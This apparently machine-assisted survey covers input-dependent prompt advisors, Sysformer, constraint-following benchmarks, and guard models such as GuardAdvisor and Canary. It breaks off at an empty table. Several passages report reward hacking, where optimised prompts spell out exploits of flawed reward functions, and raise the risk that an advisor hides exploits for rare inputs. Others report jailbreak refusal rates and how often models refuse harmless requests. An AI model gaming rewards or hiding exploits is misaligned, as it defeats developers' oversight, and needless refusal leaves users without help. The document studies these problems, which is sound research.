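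In Matei's case the advice also contains an 11-word sample review of *Frankenstein*, which the main model could copy to earn a reward of 0.91. If it did, the advisor would be writing the answer and the main model would add little. This hardly matters for a ten-word book review, but a small advisor that drafts medical answers would introduce its own errors.

Asawa and colleagues take the advice's successful transfer to other models as evidence that it is interpretable. Unintelligible prompts can also transfer, which weakens this evidence. *RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to find short prompts for language tasks, and the results tended to be gibberish that still worked on other models. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) optimised prompts on the open model Vicuna to have the same effect as ordinary prompts, and the results were mostly unintelligible to people. It tested 100 of them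 on other models, with GPT-4 as the judge. On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the prompts produced answers with the top rating.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that such gibberish appears because the problem is badly posed. Many different prompts can lead to the same answer, and a search based only on the answer does not favor readable ones. They instead search for prompts that are both effective and likely as ordinary text.

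The penalty in GRPO for moving away from the original model works in a similar way. For a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best possible advisor writes advice c with a probability proportional to

π₀(c | x) · exp(r / β),

where π₀ is the original model. Li and colleagues derive this formula for Matryoshka. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the formula only gives a rough idea of what happens there. With the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, an extra reward of 0.5 makes a piece of advice about 270,000 times more likely. That is a lot, but a string of 20 garbled tokens, each a thousand times less likely than a normal word, starts out 10⁶⁰ times less likely than a normal sentence. The penalty should therefore keep the advice in fluent English. It offers much less protection against a fluent sentence that works for the wrong reason, since the original model might consider that sentence perfectly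 ordinary.

Fluent text can have effects that its meaning doesn't explain. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) found that the small effects of inconspicuous pieces of text on a model's answer add up when the pieces are combined in one prompt, and can strongly control the answer.

There is also evidence that optimised prompts can accurately describe the behaviour they produce, even when it is bad. A paper by a fellow of MATS, an AI safety research training programme, applied GEPA to tasks with flawed reward functions that let a model score well without doing the work properly. The optimised system prompts described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those descriptions made the model behave better and preserved the legitimate gains. The likely reason, according to a LessWrong post about the paper, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, is that GEPA changes only the prompt, so any strategy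 it learns has to be written there.

That reason applies only in part to a trained advisor, which stores what it has learned in its weights. A developer can read what the advisor recommends for one input but can't see the rule behind it, and the advisor could recommend an exploit only for certain rare requests. The developer also can't delete the exploit from a single prompt, and would have to check every piece of advice or retrain the advisor with a better reward.

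A third model could paraphrase each piece of advice to help settle whether the advice works through its meaning. Unchanged rewards would mean that it does, while a drop would mean that the advisor had learned wordings that affect the main model in some other way. Asawa and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Steering with vectors nobody can read

A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to change the vectors of the system prompt based on the user's message. The main model therefore receives a different system prompt for every input, but one that doesn't correspond to any words.

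The small network learns from harmful and harmless example prompts. Training makes the sentence "I am sorry I cannot help you" more likely after a harmful prompt and a helpful answer more likely after a harmless one. Optional parts of the training teach the system to separate the two kinds of prompt internally and to keep the changed vectors close to the originals. The main model's weights stay fixed, but the developer needs access to them because training has to calculate how each change in the vectors affects the output. Because of the memory this takes, the largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters.

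The table shows how often each model refused requests with a fixed system prompt and with Sysformer. The requests came from a JailbreakBench test set with about 30 harmful and about 30 harmless requests, so one request changes a figure by about 3.3 points.

| Main model | Harmless refused, fixed prompt, % | Harmless refused, Sysformer, % | Harmful refused, fixed prompt, % | Harmful refused, Sysformer, % |
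|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 6.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 93.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 70.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0 | 3.3 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 |

Sysformer made permissive models refuse more and overcautious ones refuse less. It also did better than a single set of learned vectors used for every input, which is the vector equivalent of a static prompt. Across the five models, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests ranged from 70 to 93 percentage points with Sysformer, compared with 13 to 73 with the fixed vectors. This supports using instructions that vary with the input, and unlike most of the evidence from Advisor Models, it concerns safety.

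The improvement did not extend to jailbreak attacks that were missing from the training data. Sharma and colleagues then added examples of six attacks to the training data. They write that most models learned to refuse almost all jailbreak prompts, even of unfamiliar kinds, but in a larger test on 22 attacks that were not in the training data, average refusal rates ranged from 48% to 73% across four models. They also warn that a system prompt that depends on the user's message could give attackers a new way to exploit the model.

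Sysformer changes vectors instead of writing text, so a developer can't read why it refused a request. Looking up the words nearest to the changed vectors might not help. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesizes that, for any task and any piece of text, some vectors solve the task almost as well as possible and have that text as their nearest words, even if the text is irrelevant to the task or contradicts it. A developer can at least compare written advice with the answer that follows it and see, for example, that the main model left out a warning the advisor asked for.

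## Whether the main model follows the constraint

The main model's answer can satisfy a constraint without being influenced by it. For example, the answer to the weight-loss question may recommend a dietitian because the constraint asked for one, or because the main model always does so. A developer can't tell which from seeing the constraint and a fitting answer in the log, and so needs to check separately whether the constraint suits the input, whether the answer satisfies it, and whether the constraint changed the answer.

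Whether a constraint suits the request, whether the answer satisfies it, and whether it influenced the answer are separate questions. A constraint to quote official policy texts doesn't suit a request for a bedtime story, even if the answer follows it. An answer can also satisfy a suitable constraint that had no influence on it. And a constraint can change an answer a lot without being satisfied, as when a model told to stay under 100 words cuts its reply from 400 words to 150. Most benchmarks measure only whether the answer satisfies the constraint, and PG-CE's experiments don't measure even that.

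### Removing, swapping and reversing the constraint

To find out what a constraint causes, researchers can hold the input fixed and change only the constraint. Let s(y, c) be 1 if the answer y satisfies the constraint c, and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of c on the input x is

P(s(y, c) = 1 | x, c) − P(s(y, c) = 1 | x).

The first term is adherence, and the second is how often the main model satisfies the constraint without seeing it. The grader checks both sets of answers against the same constraint.

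Removing the constraint also shortens the prompt, which might change the answer regardless of the constraint's content. A swap controls for this by replacing the constraint with one of similar length that the constraint writer produced for an unrelated input. A reversal replaces the original constraint with its opposite. The table shows invented results for 200 health questions, where the original constraint is to recommend a professional.

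| What the prompt contains | Answers that recommend a professional, % |
|---|---|
| The constraint for this question | 92 |
| No constraint | 78 |
| A constraint for a question about films | 80 |
| The reversed constraint, "do not recommend a professional" | 35 |

The main model's answers satisfy the constraint 92% of the time, but 78% do so even when the model is given no constraint. An irrelevant constraint gives 80%, so about 12 of the 14 percentage points gained come from the constraint's content. With one answer per question, the margin of error on the 12 points is about 7, so the content very likely matters. The 2-point difference between no constraint and an irrelevant one could easily be chance.

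Reversing the constraint helps when the main model already behaves well. If 98% of answers written without the constraint recommend a professional, removing it can lower that rate by at most 2 percentage points, so reversing it is a better test of whether the model responds to such constraints. But a model that responds weakly to the reversed constraint might still follow the original well, because safety training may have taught it to disregard instructions that make an answer less careful.

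*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested Claude models for unwanted habits left over from training, then repeated the tests with Anthropic's published system prompts added. The prompts made failures much less common but did not eliminate them. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from the prompts' detailed descriptions of good behaviour or from having other material in the context. Repeating the tests with an unrelated prompt of the same length would have helped to separate these explanations.

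### Checking by program and by judge

A program that checks a constraint gives the same result every time, but someone has to decide how strict it should be. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) reports a strict score for the answer as written and a loose score that first removes opening or closing lines and some formatting, so that a line like "Here is your summary" doesn't make an answer fail a word-count constraint. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives partial credit in addition to a pass or fail. An answer of 48 words instead of the required 50 fails but gets partial credit of about 0.96.

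Programs can also grade the wrong text. Vasileva's program scored the text between two answer tags, or the full response if there were no tags. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. The program may have graded some of these models' reasoning as if it were the answer, so their scores may understate how well they follow constraints.

Checking tone and neutrality requires a judge, which is usually another language model. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, used GPT-4o to decide whether answers obeyed the rules in a system prompt. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels on 94% of 134 answers. It had a list of the specific rules for each system prompt, and the researchers had chosen rules that an answer clearly passes or fails, such as "Respond only in English" rather than "respond humorously". Agreement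 would probably be lower for the tone constraints that PG-CE writes.

Asking a judge to pick the better of two answers doesn't test whether the main model followed a constraint. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) reports that in LLMBar, an older test set for judges, the preferred answer may violate constraints that the other answer satisfies. The paper therefore introduces a set of 820 instructions and outputs with a label for each constraint. In Huang and colleagues' comparisons of answers with and without advice, a higher win rate shows that the judge preferred the advised answers, but not that the main model followed the advice.

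Judging also becomes harder as the number of constraints grows. Vasileva avoided model judges because a judge may fail on the same long lists of constraints as the models it grades.

If a judge wrongly rejects a share e₁ of satisfying answers and wrongly accepts a share e₂ of the others, then

measured effect = (1 − e₁ − e₂) × true effect.

If the judge's false positive and false negative rates are both 6%, a true effect of 12 points would be measured as about 10.6. This calculation assumes that the error rates are the same with and without the constraint. They may differ if, for instance, an answer begins "Here is a friendly and supportive reply" and the judge rates it as friendly because of that opening. Hiding which prompt produced each answer removes another source of bias but doesn't prevent this error.

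### When GPT-3 mentioned the politicians

In 2022, the best-known language models often broke simple written constraints. *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark called COGNAC to measure this. One prompt gives three example sentences about citizens of the United Kingdom and asks for more that don't mention any politician. GPT-3 continued with a sentence about William Lamb, a former Prime Minister. Two of the three examples were also about politicians, so they conflicted with the constraint.

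Half of the benchmark uses facts about people from the database Wikidata. The other half uses WordNet, a database of word meanings, for tasks such as writing about motor vehicles but not cars. A program checks each output against the names and words in these databases. The table shows the WordNet results, including those for CognacGen, a method by Chen and colleagues that changes the main model's token probabilities.

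| Model | On topic, % | Broke the constraint, % | On topic without breaking it, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 86.8 | 74.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 57.0 | 34.8 | 22.4 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 82.6 | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| CognacGen with GPT-2 XL | 54.8 | 22.4 | 32.4 |

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, did far better overall than GPT-3, mostly because it stayed on topic. The share of all outputs that broke the constraint was nearly the same for both models. That comparison is somewhat unfair to InstructGPT, because GPT-3 went off topic more often, and an off-topic text is unlikely to mention whatever the constraint forbids, such as a car. Among on-topic outputs, GPT-3 broke the constraint about 61% of the time and InstructGPT about 41%. On the Wikidata tasks, GPT-3 succeeded in 20.2% of cases and InstructGPT in 41.9%.

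For the Wikidata tasks, Chen and colleagues forbade whatever GPT-2 XL was most likely to write. A model that ignores such a constraint will usually break it, so compliance is evidence that the constraint affected the output.

### Which constraints newer models follow

Results since then depend heavily on the kind of constraint. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, has 25 constraint templates that a program can check. By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and added them to 300 real user prompts. On this benchmark, IFBench, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that models had overfitted to the IFEval constraints, but the new constraints were deliberately challenging, so the drop doesn't measure overfitting alone.

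*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o on one constraint at a time. The model always included a title and always avoided commas when told to. It included required keywords in 98% of cases and avoided forbidden ones in 95%, but it wrote the right number of sentences in only 73% and met a specific character count in only 62%. Counting is hard for a model that writes one token at a time because it has to keep track of the total until the end, while avoiding commas only requires the same simple choice at each token.

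*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) includes constraints closer to style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided given keywords in 99.6% of its outputs but avoided unsupported superlatives in only 74.6%. It kept Flesch Reading Ease between 70 and 80 in 60.2% of outputs, compared with 77.4% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so a generally more capable model is not always easier to steer on a particular attribute. All seven models tested avoided contradictions at least 99% of the time, but they would probably have done so without the instruction, so these scores are weak evidence that the constraint worked.

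These benchmarks mostly leave out constraints such as "friendly and supportive" because no program can check them. Current models can easily write in a friendly tone, but the benchmarks don't measure how reliably models keep that tone when an answer must include bad news or a warning.

### How many constraints fit in one prompt

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included every word on a list of between 10 and 500 words. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect on lists of up to 150 words or more, while GPT-4o got worse quickly as the list grew. With 500 words, the best model included 68%. When models missed a word, they usually left it out completely instead of using a variant such as "accountable" for "accountability". Most models' reports stayed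 coherent, which makes the missing words easy to overlook.

This result is already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026) repeated the test and found that newer models included all or nearly all of the words when given 500. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of 5,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, and its blog post is based on relatively few runs, including 92 calls to GPT-5.5. But its results for three older models were close to the original ones.

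A report that includes 99% of the required words still fails some of the constraints. If each of 500 words independently had a 99% chance of appearing, only 0.7% of reports would contain them all. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) counted how often an answer followed every rule. The rules covered word counts, required and forbidden words, paragraph counts and exact opening or closing text. With 80 rules, none of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, produced a perfect answer. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

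When the constraints are harder to combine, models fail with far fewer of them. Vasileva tested 15 models on 36 kinds of constraint, with between 1 and 12 in each prompt. GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint in most answers when given up to six, but in fewer than half when given seven. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half with six, and 12 of the 15 models did so with three or fewer. Averaged over all models, the chance of satisfying every constraint fell from about 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy that doesn't contain the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Few constraint writers would produce such a combination, so seven is not a general limit.

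Vasileva found that failures within a model were almost independent of each other. If a constraint has k requirements and the main model meets each with probability p, independence gives

P(all satisfied) = pᵏ.

A PG-CE constraint might specify a tone, three key points and two things to avoid. If the main model met each of these six requirements 95% of the time, it would meet all six in about 74% of answers. At 99% each, it would do so in 94%. Multiplying the rates this way doesn't work for averages over several models. In Vasileva's test, models given eight requirements met 40.7% of them on average. Multiplying would predict that they met all eight in less than 0.1% of answers, but they did so in 5.7%. Much of the difference is due to the strong models, which produce most of the perfect answers.

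Long static prompts have the same problem. Mu and colleagues added 1 to 20 rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required the model to output certain text under a certain condition. Mu and colleagues then sent messages that met the conditions. The success rates of GPT-4o, o3-mini and three other models approached zero as the number of rules grew. Real system prompts in their collection averaged 5.1 rules.

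This is one of the better arguments for a constraint writer. The writer can check the conditions and pass on only the rule that applies, so the main model has one rule to follow instead of 20. The system then depends on the writer to pick the right rule. The constraint also has to stay short, since a writer that adds ten requirements to each question would again give the main model too many rules to follow.

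The position of a constraint can also affect whether the model follows it. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models favoured earlier items in the list, most strongly with 150 to 200 instructions. Vasileva tested at most 12 constraints and found that their order had almost no effect. Mu and colleagues moved IFEval's constraints from the user message to the system message and found that models good at following them in one place were not always good at following them in the other. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, moving the rules from one place to the other helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one. A developer therefore has to test the placement on the main model they will use.

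### Side effects of a constraint that works

A main model may satisfy a constraint but also change something it wasn't asked to change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured this with rewriting tasks. It scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, which makes each text a point in a four-dimensional space. A request describes a move from the original point z₀ to a target z*, and the model's rewrite lands at a point ẑ.

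Miscalibration measures the error along the requested direction, and the side-effect score measures movement at right angles to it. Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read and no more formal, and the rewrite is 0.3 harder and 0.4 more formal. The rewrite fell short by 0.1 out of 0.4, so the miscalibration is 25%. It moved a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, including 0.4 sideways, so the side-effect score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A test of reading difficulty alone would have missed the change in formality and rated the rewrite fairly successful.

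In the main experiment, with 64 texts and 32 goals for each, Llama 3.3 70B had the best median side-effect score of the models, 0.718. Larger and newer models moved closer to the requested amount but had almost as many side effects as smaller ones. When researchers asked for harder text, the models also made it more formal. Llama 3.3 70B had a larger overall error when it had to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions (0.535) than in the same direction (0.404).

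These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks involve rewriting a text instead of answering a question, but the same kind of side effect could occur with PG-CE's professional constraints. An instruction to use a professional tone might make medical advice harder to understand, even though reading level isn't part of the constraint. Telling the model not to change anything else may not prevent this, because prompts with that instruction still left severe side effects. A swap test should therefore measure several attributes of the answer, including some that the constraint doesn't mention.

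### Training the main model to comply

Developers who have the main model's weights can train it to follow constraints. Zhou and colleagues' method, InstructCTG, needs no grader for the model's attempts because its training sentences already satisfy their constraints. RECAST (2025) uses harder examples. According to Vasileva, it combines more than 13 constraints in one example and proposes reinforcement learning with verifiable constraints. RECAST groups its results into four broad levels of difficulty, so it is hard to see how many constraints a model can be given before it begins to fail.

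Pyatkin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning. They appended several constraints to each training prompt, sampled 16 answers, used a program to check which constraints each answer met, and rewarded the model for each one. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu model improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data. On IFBench's constraints about words, the model's score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though the test prompts had at most three.

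The training also taught the model to prioritize the constraint over the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. Many models write a usable recipe but break the rule, while models with this training tend to follow the rule at the expense of the recipe. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to general requests, the Tülu model's score fell by more than a third, from 33.5 to 21.3, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm as slight. They suggest adding a reward for general answer quality.

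A main model that follows constraints more reliably also follows bad ones. The safest training would therefore teach it to check whether a constraint is suitable, but a program that counts words can't teach this.

Mu and colleagues trained on more realistic examples, taking 1,850 system prompts from public collections of custom assistants and generating about ten user messages for each, half of which conflicted with the prompt's rules. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting model followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on all of their benchmarks. Training on the pairs had a particularly large effect, perhaps because the rules usually had clear right and wrong answers.

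### Checking the answer and trying again

A system can also check the finished answer and ask the main model to correct it. This works with closed-weight models and adds a comparison between draft and plan, which reasoning models rarely make on writing tasks. But the gains are modest. Mu and colleagues had their trained models reread their answers and edit them to follow the system prompt better, which helped on some benchmarks and not on others. In Vasileva's experiments, self-correction let models handle only one or two more constraints before they began to fail, and planning before writing made no difference.

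Generating five answers and keeping the best also let the model follow only one or two more constraints. If attempts were independent, a 13% chance of success on each would give about a 50% chance that at least one of the five succeeds, since 1 − (1 − 0.13)⁵ ≈ 0.5. On Vasileva's fitted curve, the success rate of a single try drops from 50% to 13% when three to four constraints are added, so five independent tries should have gained about that many. The smaller gain suggests that a model tends to fail on the same constraints each time, although the curve averages over very different models.

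Choosing among several answers can still help with attributes that vary more. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the best of four rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B had a lower error than a single rewrite by GPT-4.1 (0.404 compared with 0.429). Each further doubling of the number of rewrites reduced the error by at most 0.031. This method needs a reliable score, because a tone judge that makes mistakes will sometimes choose an answer because it misjudged the tone.

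### Enforcing a constraint during generation

With access to the main model's token probabilities, a developer can strengthen the effect of a constraint instead of hoping that the model follows it. Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the constraint and increases the difference between the two predictions:

log p′(w) = log p(w | x) + γ · [log p(w | x, c) − log p(w | x)] + constant.

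Here w is a possible next token, and γ = 1 gives the ordinary model with the constraint. Suppose the word "doctor" has a probability of 2% without the constraint and 6% with it. If γ is 2, the word's weight becomes 0.06 × (0.06 / 0.02) = 0.18 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. In effect, the method runs a removal test at every token and amplifies the difference it finds. In experiments by Mu and colleagues, it improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all benchmarks but helped little or not at all after they had trained the model to follow system prompts. It can't help when the constraint doesn't change the model's probabilities.

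CognacGen instead uses a list of words. A copy of the language model reads the instruction and writes examples of the topic and of what the main model must avoid, such as names of politicians. This copy is a constraint writer of a kind, but its output goes into the probability calculation instead of the prompt. The main model's score o(w) for each token becomes

o(w) + α · [w continues a topic example] − β · [w continues a forbidden example],

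where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The method arranges the examples in a tree to handle names of several tokens. For a list of wines, "noir" and "gris" come up only after "pinot". Without the tree, the success rate on Wikidata fell from 35.8% to 10.4%.

The quality of the list largely determines whether this works. With a list the model wrote itself, 14.2% of the outputs on the Wikidata development set still broke the constraint. When Chen and colleagues took the list from the database instead, only 0.4% did. The database also supplied the grading program's answers, so it was complete by definition. No complete list exists for "remarks that judge the user's body".

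A hard guarantee requires a rule that a program can check at every step. Ctrl-G, a system from 2024, represents such rules as finite automata, which are machines that move between a fixed number of states. If an answer must contain "dietitian", the automaton needs only two states, "not yet written" and "written". While the automaton is in the first state, the system sets the probability of ending the answer to zero, so the answer can't end without the word.

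The word should also appear in a sensible place, and the system therefore has to look ahead. If C is the event that the finished text satisfies the rule, the ideal next-token probability is

p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, C) ∝ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) · p(C | y₁, …, yᵢ).

Calculating the last factor exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of just 20 tokens. Ctrl-G estimates the factor with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text for which the sum is manageable. The automaton guarantees that the word appears, and the estimate helps the main model lead up to it naturally.

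Tone cannbe expressed as an automaton, because whether an answer is friendly depends on the whole text and on the reader, and a hurtful remark can follow a kind opening. A classifier could estimate the probability that the finished answer will be friendly, as GeDi does with toxicity, but enforcement could then guarantee at most a high classifier score. Even with a keyword, enforcement guarantees only that the word appears, not how it is used. An answer required to contain "dietitian" could say "You don't need to see a dietitian."

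## Guidance in place of refusal for risky requests

A refusal is a constraint that a system can enforce completely, because a program can discard the main model's answer, or never request one, and show the user a fixed sentence. But everyone whose request looks risky then gets the same sentence, including people with a good reason to ask.

### One request under hard and soft gating

Suppose a guardian reads the question about crushing a father's heart pills into his food and labels it "harmful" because it involves medicating the father without his consent. Under hard gating, the user reads "I can't help with that." Some guard models add a reason, so the user may learn why the question was flagged but still gets no answer.

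Under soft gating, the main model receives the question and the guardian's explanation. The prompt below follows the template that Huang and colleagues print, with an invented question and explanation:

> My father refuses his heart pills. Is it safe and legal to crush them into his food?
>
> The guard model gives suggestions for this query: Trustworthiness concern: harmful. The user is asking about giving an adult medication without his knowledge, which may violate his right to refuse treatment. Crushing some tablets can also release the whole dose at once.

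A capable main model could then answer that some tablets are dangerous to crush, that a pharmacist may know of a liquid version, and that hiding medicine from an adult who can decide for himself may be illegal. It could also refuse, or ignore the explanation and suggest foods that hide the taste.

Given a request x, the guardian outputs a label l and an explanation e. If l is "harmful", hard gating sets the response y to a fixed refusal R, while soft gating samples y from the main model's distribution p(y | x, l, e). The methods differ only on requests that the guardian flags. If the guardian misses a harmful request, the main model receives it without a warning under either method.

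If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, a guardian with GuardAdvisor's test-set accuracy would flag roughly 86 harmful requests and 487 harmless ones. Hard gating would refuse all 573. Soft gating would let the main model answer the 487 harmless ones, but if the model also gave unsafe answers to 5% of the flagged harmful requests despite the warning (an invented rate), about four unsafe answers would get through. That is probably a good trade if those answers are rude jokes, but a single explanation of how to make a nerve agent could do more harm than the 487 harmless answers do good.

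Huang and colleagues also argue that soft gating lets the main model keep following its "model spec", a document in which a developer sets out how the model should behave. For example, a company might allow its writing assistant to produce love scenes and then add a guard model that someone else trained to refuse anything sexual. Hard gating would always enforce the guard's stricter policy. With soft gating, the explanation only points out a possible problem, and the main model still applies its own spec.

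### Rules for chatbots that agreed too readily

When Kim and colleagues worked on Canary and Prost, chatbots often went along with whatever the user said. When a user remarked, "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", GPT-3 and two other language models all condoned the user's silence. A common safeguard was to change the subject with a canned line such as "Do you want to talk about something else?" Kim and colleagues objected that such lines disrupt the conversation and can exclude people who want to talk about race or gender.

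ProsocialDialog is a dataset for teaching models to reply better to objectionable remarks. In each of its 58,137 conversations, one speaker says something objectionable and the other responds constructively. GPT-3 wrote the objectionable speaker's lines because writing hateful messages can harm the people who do it. The opening remarks came from three existing datasets of moral situations and offensive posts. For example, GPT-3 turned the description "not getting treatment for my sick child" into a sentence that a user might type.

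Crowdworkers then chose or wrote one or two rules-of-thumb and based a reply on them. Their instructions recommended showing empathy and suggesting a better course of action, without being harsh or accusatory. GPT-3 responded in character, and the workers replied again, for up to six turns in total. Three other workers checked each conversation for incoherent or harsh replies. The researchers sent 13.9% of the conversations back for rewriting after the first check and 3.5% after the second.

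Canary learned its labels and rules from these conversations and from three collections of everyday conversation, which were included to provide enough harmless talk. The rules it wrote for unseen conversations had a word overlap (F1) of 43.3 with the human-written rules, compared with 38.9 for the T5 model without earlier training on norms. Different rules can suit the same remark, so a moderate overlap doesn't mean that most of Canary's rules were wrong.

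Kim and colleagues tested whether Canary's rules could steer another model, using 600 test conversations that Canary had labeled as something other than casual. GPT-3 and InstructGPT each replied with and without the rules. Crowdworkers preferred the replies with rules about two to three times as often as those without, both overall and on prosociality. The replies with rules were as good or better on engagement, respect and coherence. GPT-3 with Canary matched InstructGPT overall and beat it on prosociality, although OpenAI had trained InstructGPT much further.

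The prompt with a rule also included an instruction to explain the rule gently, which the prompt without a rule lacked. That instruction alone might have improved the replies. The swap test described in the previous section, in which GPT-3 received irrelevant or random rules in place of Canary's, helps to rule this out. Judges preferred the replies with Canary's rules in 55.7% of cases and the others in 28.4%, which indicates that the content of the rules mattered.

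The 600 conversations came from the same collection as Canary's training data, and Canary had flagged all of them, so the test can't show what a rule does to a harmless conversation that Canary flags by mistake. To compare prosociality, the judges were asked which reply "better implies that the other speaker should behave prosocially". This wording favors replies that state a norm outright, which a user might find preachy. Both main models are also old, and a current assistant would probably object to the overdose remark without any rule.

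### More disagreement, and more replies rated offensive

Kim and colleagues tested Prost on offensive Reddit remarks from the ToxiChat dataset. The table adds GPT-3 and InstructGPT to the comparison between the two versions of Prost. The last column shows how many replies contained a phrase from a list of toxic phrases.

| Model | Disagreed with the remark, % | Agreed, % | Rated offensive by a classifier, % | Contained a listed phrase, % |
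|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11.2 | 18.6 | 41.0 | 26.6 |
| InstructGPT | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Prost, reply only | 14.8 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Prost, rule first | 38.7 | 4.6 | 19.3 | 13.3 |

The rule-first version disagreed more but also had more replies rated offensive, possibly because the classifier misread replies that repeat an insult to reject it. Kim and colleagues give the example "It's not right to think gays are animals". A phrase list can't recognise negation, so the last column is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

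InstructGPT seems safest when judged only by how often its replies are offensive, but 90% of its replies were neutral. Kim and colleagues argue that a neutral reply to a toxic remark can look like approval. By that standard, Prost's rule-first version did best because it disagreed most often and agreed least often.

The result also matters for products that filter the main model's finished answers. If a constraint names the insult, the main model may repeat it, and a toxicity filter could then block the replies the constraint was supposed to produce.

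### Rules that don't fit the conversation

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Canary sometimes writes rules irrelevant to the conversation. The comparison with random rules suggests that such mistakes remove most of the benefit.

Das and Srihari (2024), in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, built another rule generator to address this problem. Like Canary, it produces a safety label and a rule. They put control tokens before the conversation, an idea from CTRL, and the model learned during training what the tokens mean. Two of the tokens are named "objective-voice" and "lexical-overlap", which suggests they control how impersonal the rule sounds and how many words it shares with the conversation. Das and Srihari say the tokens ensure the rule is faithful to its context.

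Sharing words with a message is only weak evidence that a constraint is relevant to it, though. "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun" shares several words with a message from someone who wonders whether chest pain justifies calling 911, but it could be dangerous as a constraint on the reply.

Das and Srihari used the rules to help train a small T5 model for everyday conversation. A classifier flagged about 13.7% of the model's replies as problematic, compared with about 15.4% without the rules. The gain is modest, and the measurement is not very reliable, because the classifier's labels agreed only moderately with a human reader's and the system seems to have used the same classifier to choose its replies.

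The paper also describes how training on hostile conversations can backfire. Das and Srihari fine-tuned four language models on ProsocialDialog and then on ordinary, empathetic conversations. A considerable share of the models' replies to casual messages were still problematic. Some treated an innocent remark as wrongdoing, because the model had overgeneralised from the hostile examples. GuardAdvisor had a similar problem in its first stage of training.

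### How GuardAdvisor became over-cautious

Huang and colleagues trained GuardAdvisor on GuardSet, which combines more than 55 public datasets and contains over 208,000 inputs. Of the 200,314 training inputs, about 103,700 are harmful, and two-thirds of those come from one collection, WildJailbreak. About 82,300 are plainly harmless, mostly exam questions, maths problems, programming tasks and general instructions. The remaining 14,300 or so are harmless inputs that test honesty or robustness to noise.

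DeepSeek-R1 wrote an explanation of 30 to 100 words for each input. Its prompt included the label it had to justify, so if a dataset had labeled an input wrongly, the explanation would support the wrong label. GPT-4o mini then removed examples in which the explanation and the label didn't match.

Unlike PG-CE's constraints, which describe what the answer should be like, the explanations describe what is wrong with the input. For a request to show the live weather forecast for Paris, the explanation is that the model can't access current data and might present old information as new. The main model has to infer that its answer should state this limitation and perhaps suggest a weather website.

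GuardAdvisor started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Supervised training taught it to imitate the labels and explanations. More of this training data made it better at recognising harmful inputs but worse at recognising harmless ones. Huang and colleagues then trained it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm also used for Asawa and colleagues' advisors, and penalised it for moving away from the supervised model.

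When the harmless examples for this stage resembled those from the supervised stage, the training reward became nearly perfect while accuracy on harmless test inputs fell. The researchers therefore added harmless datasets that the model hadn't seen, and finally balanced the categories.

| Training | Harmless inputs correct, % | Harmful inputs correct, % |
|---|---|---|
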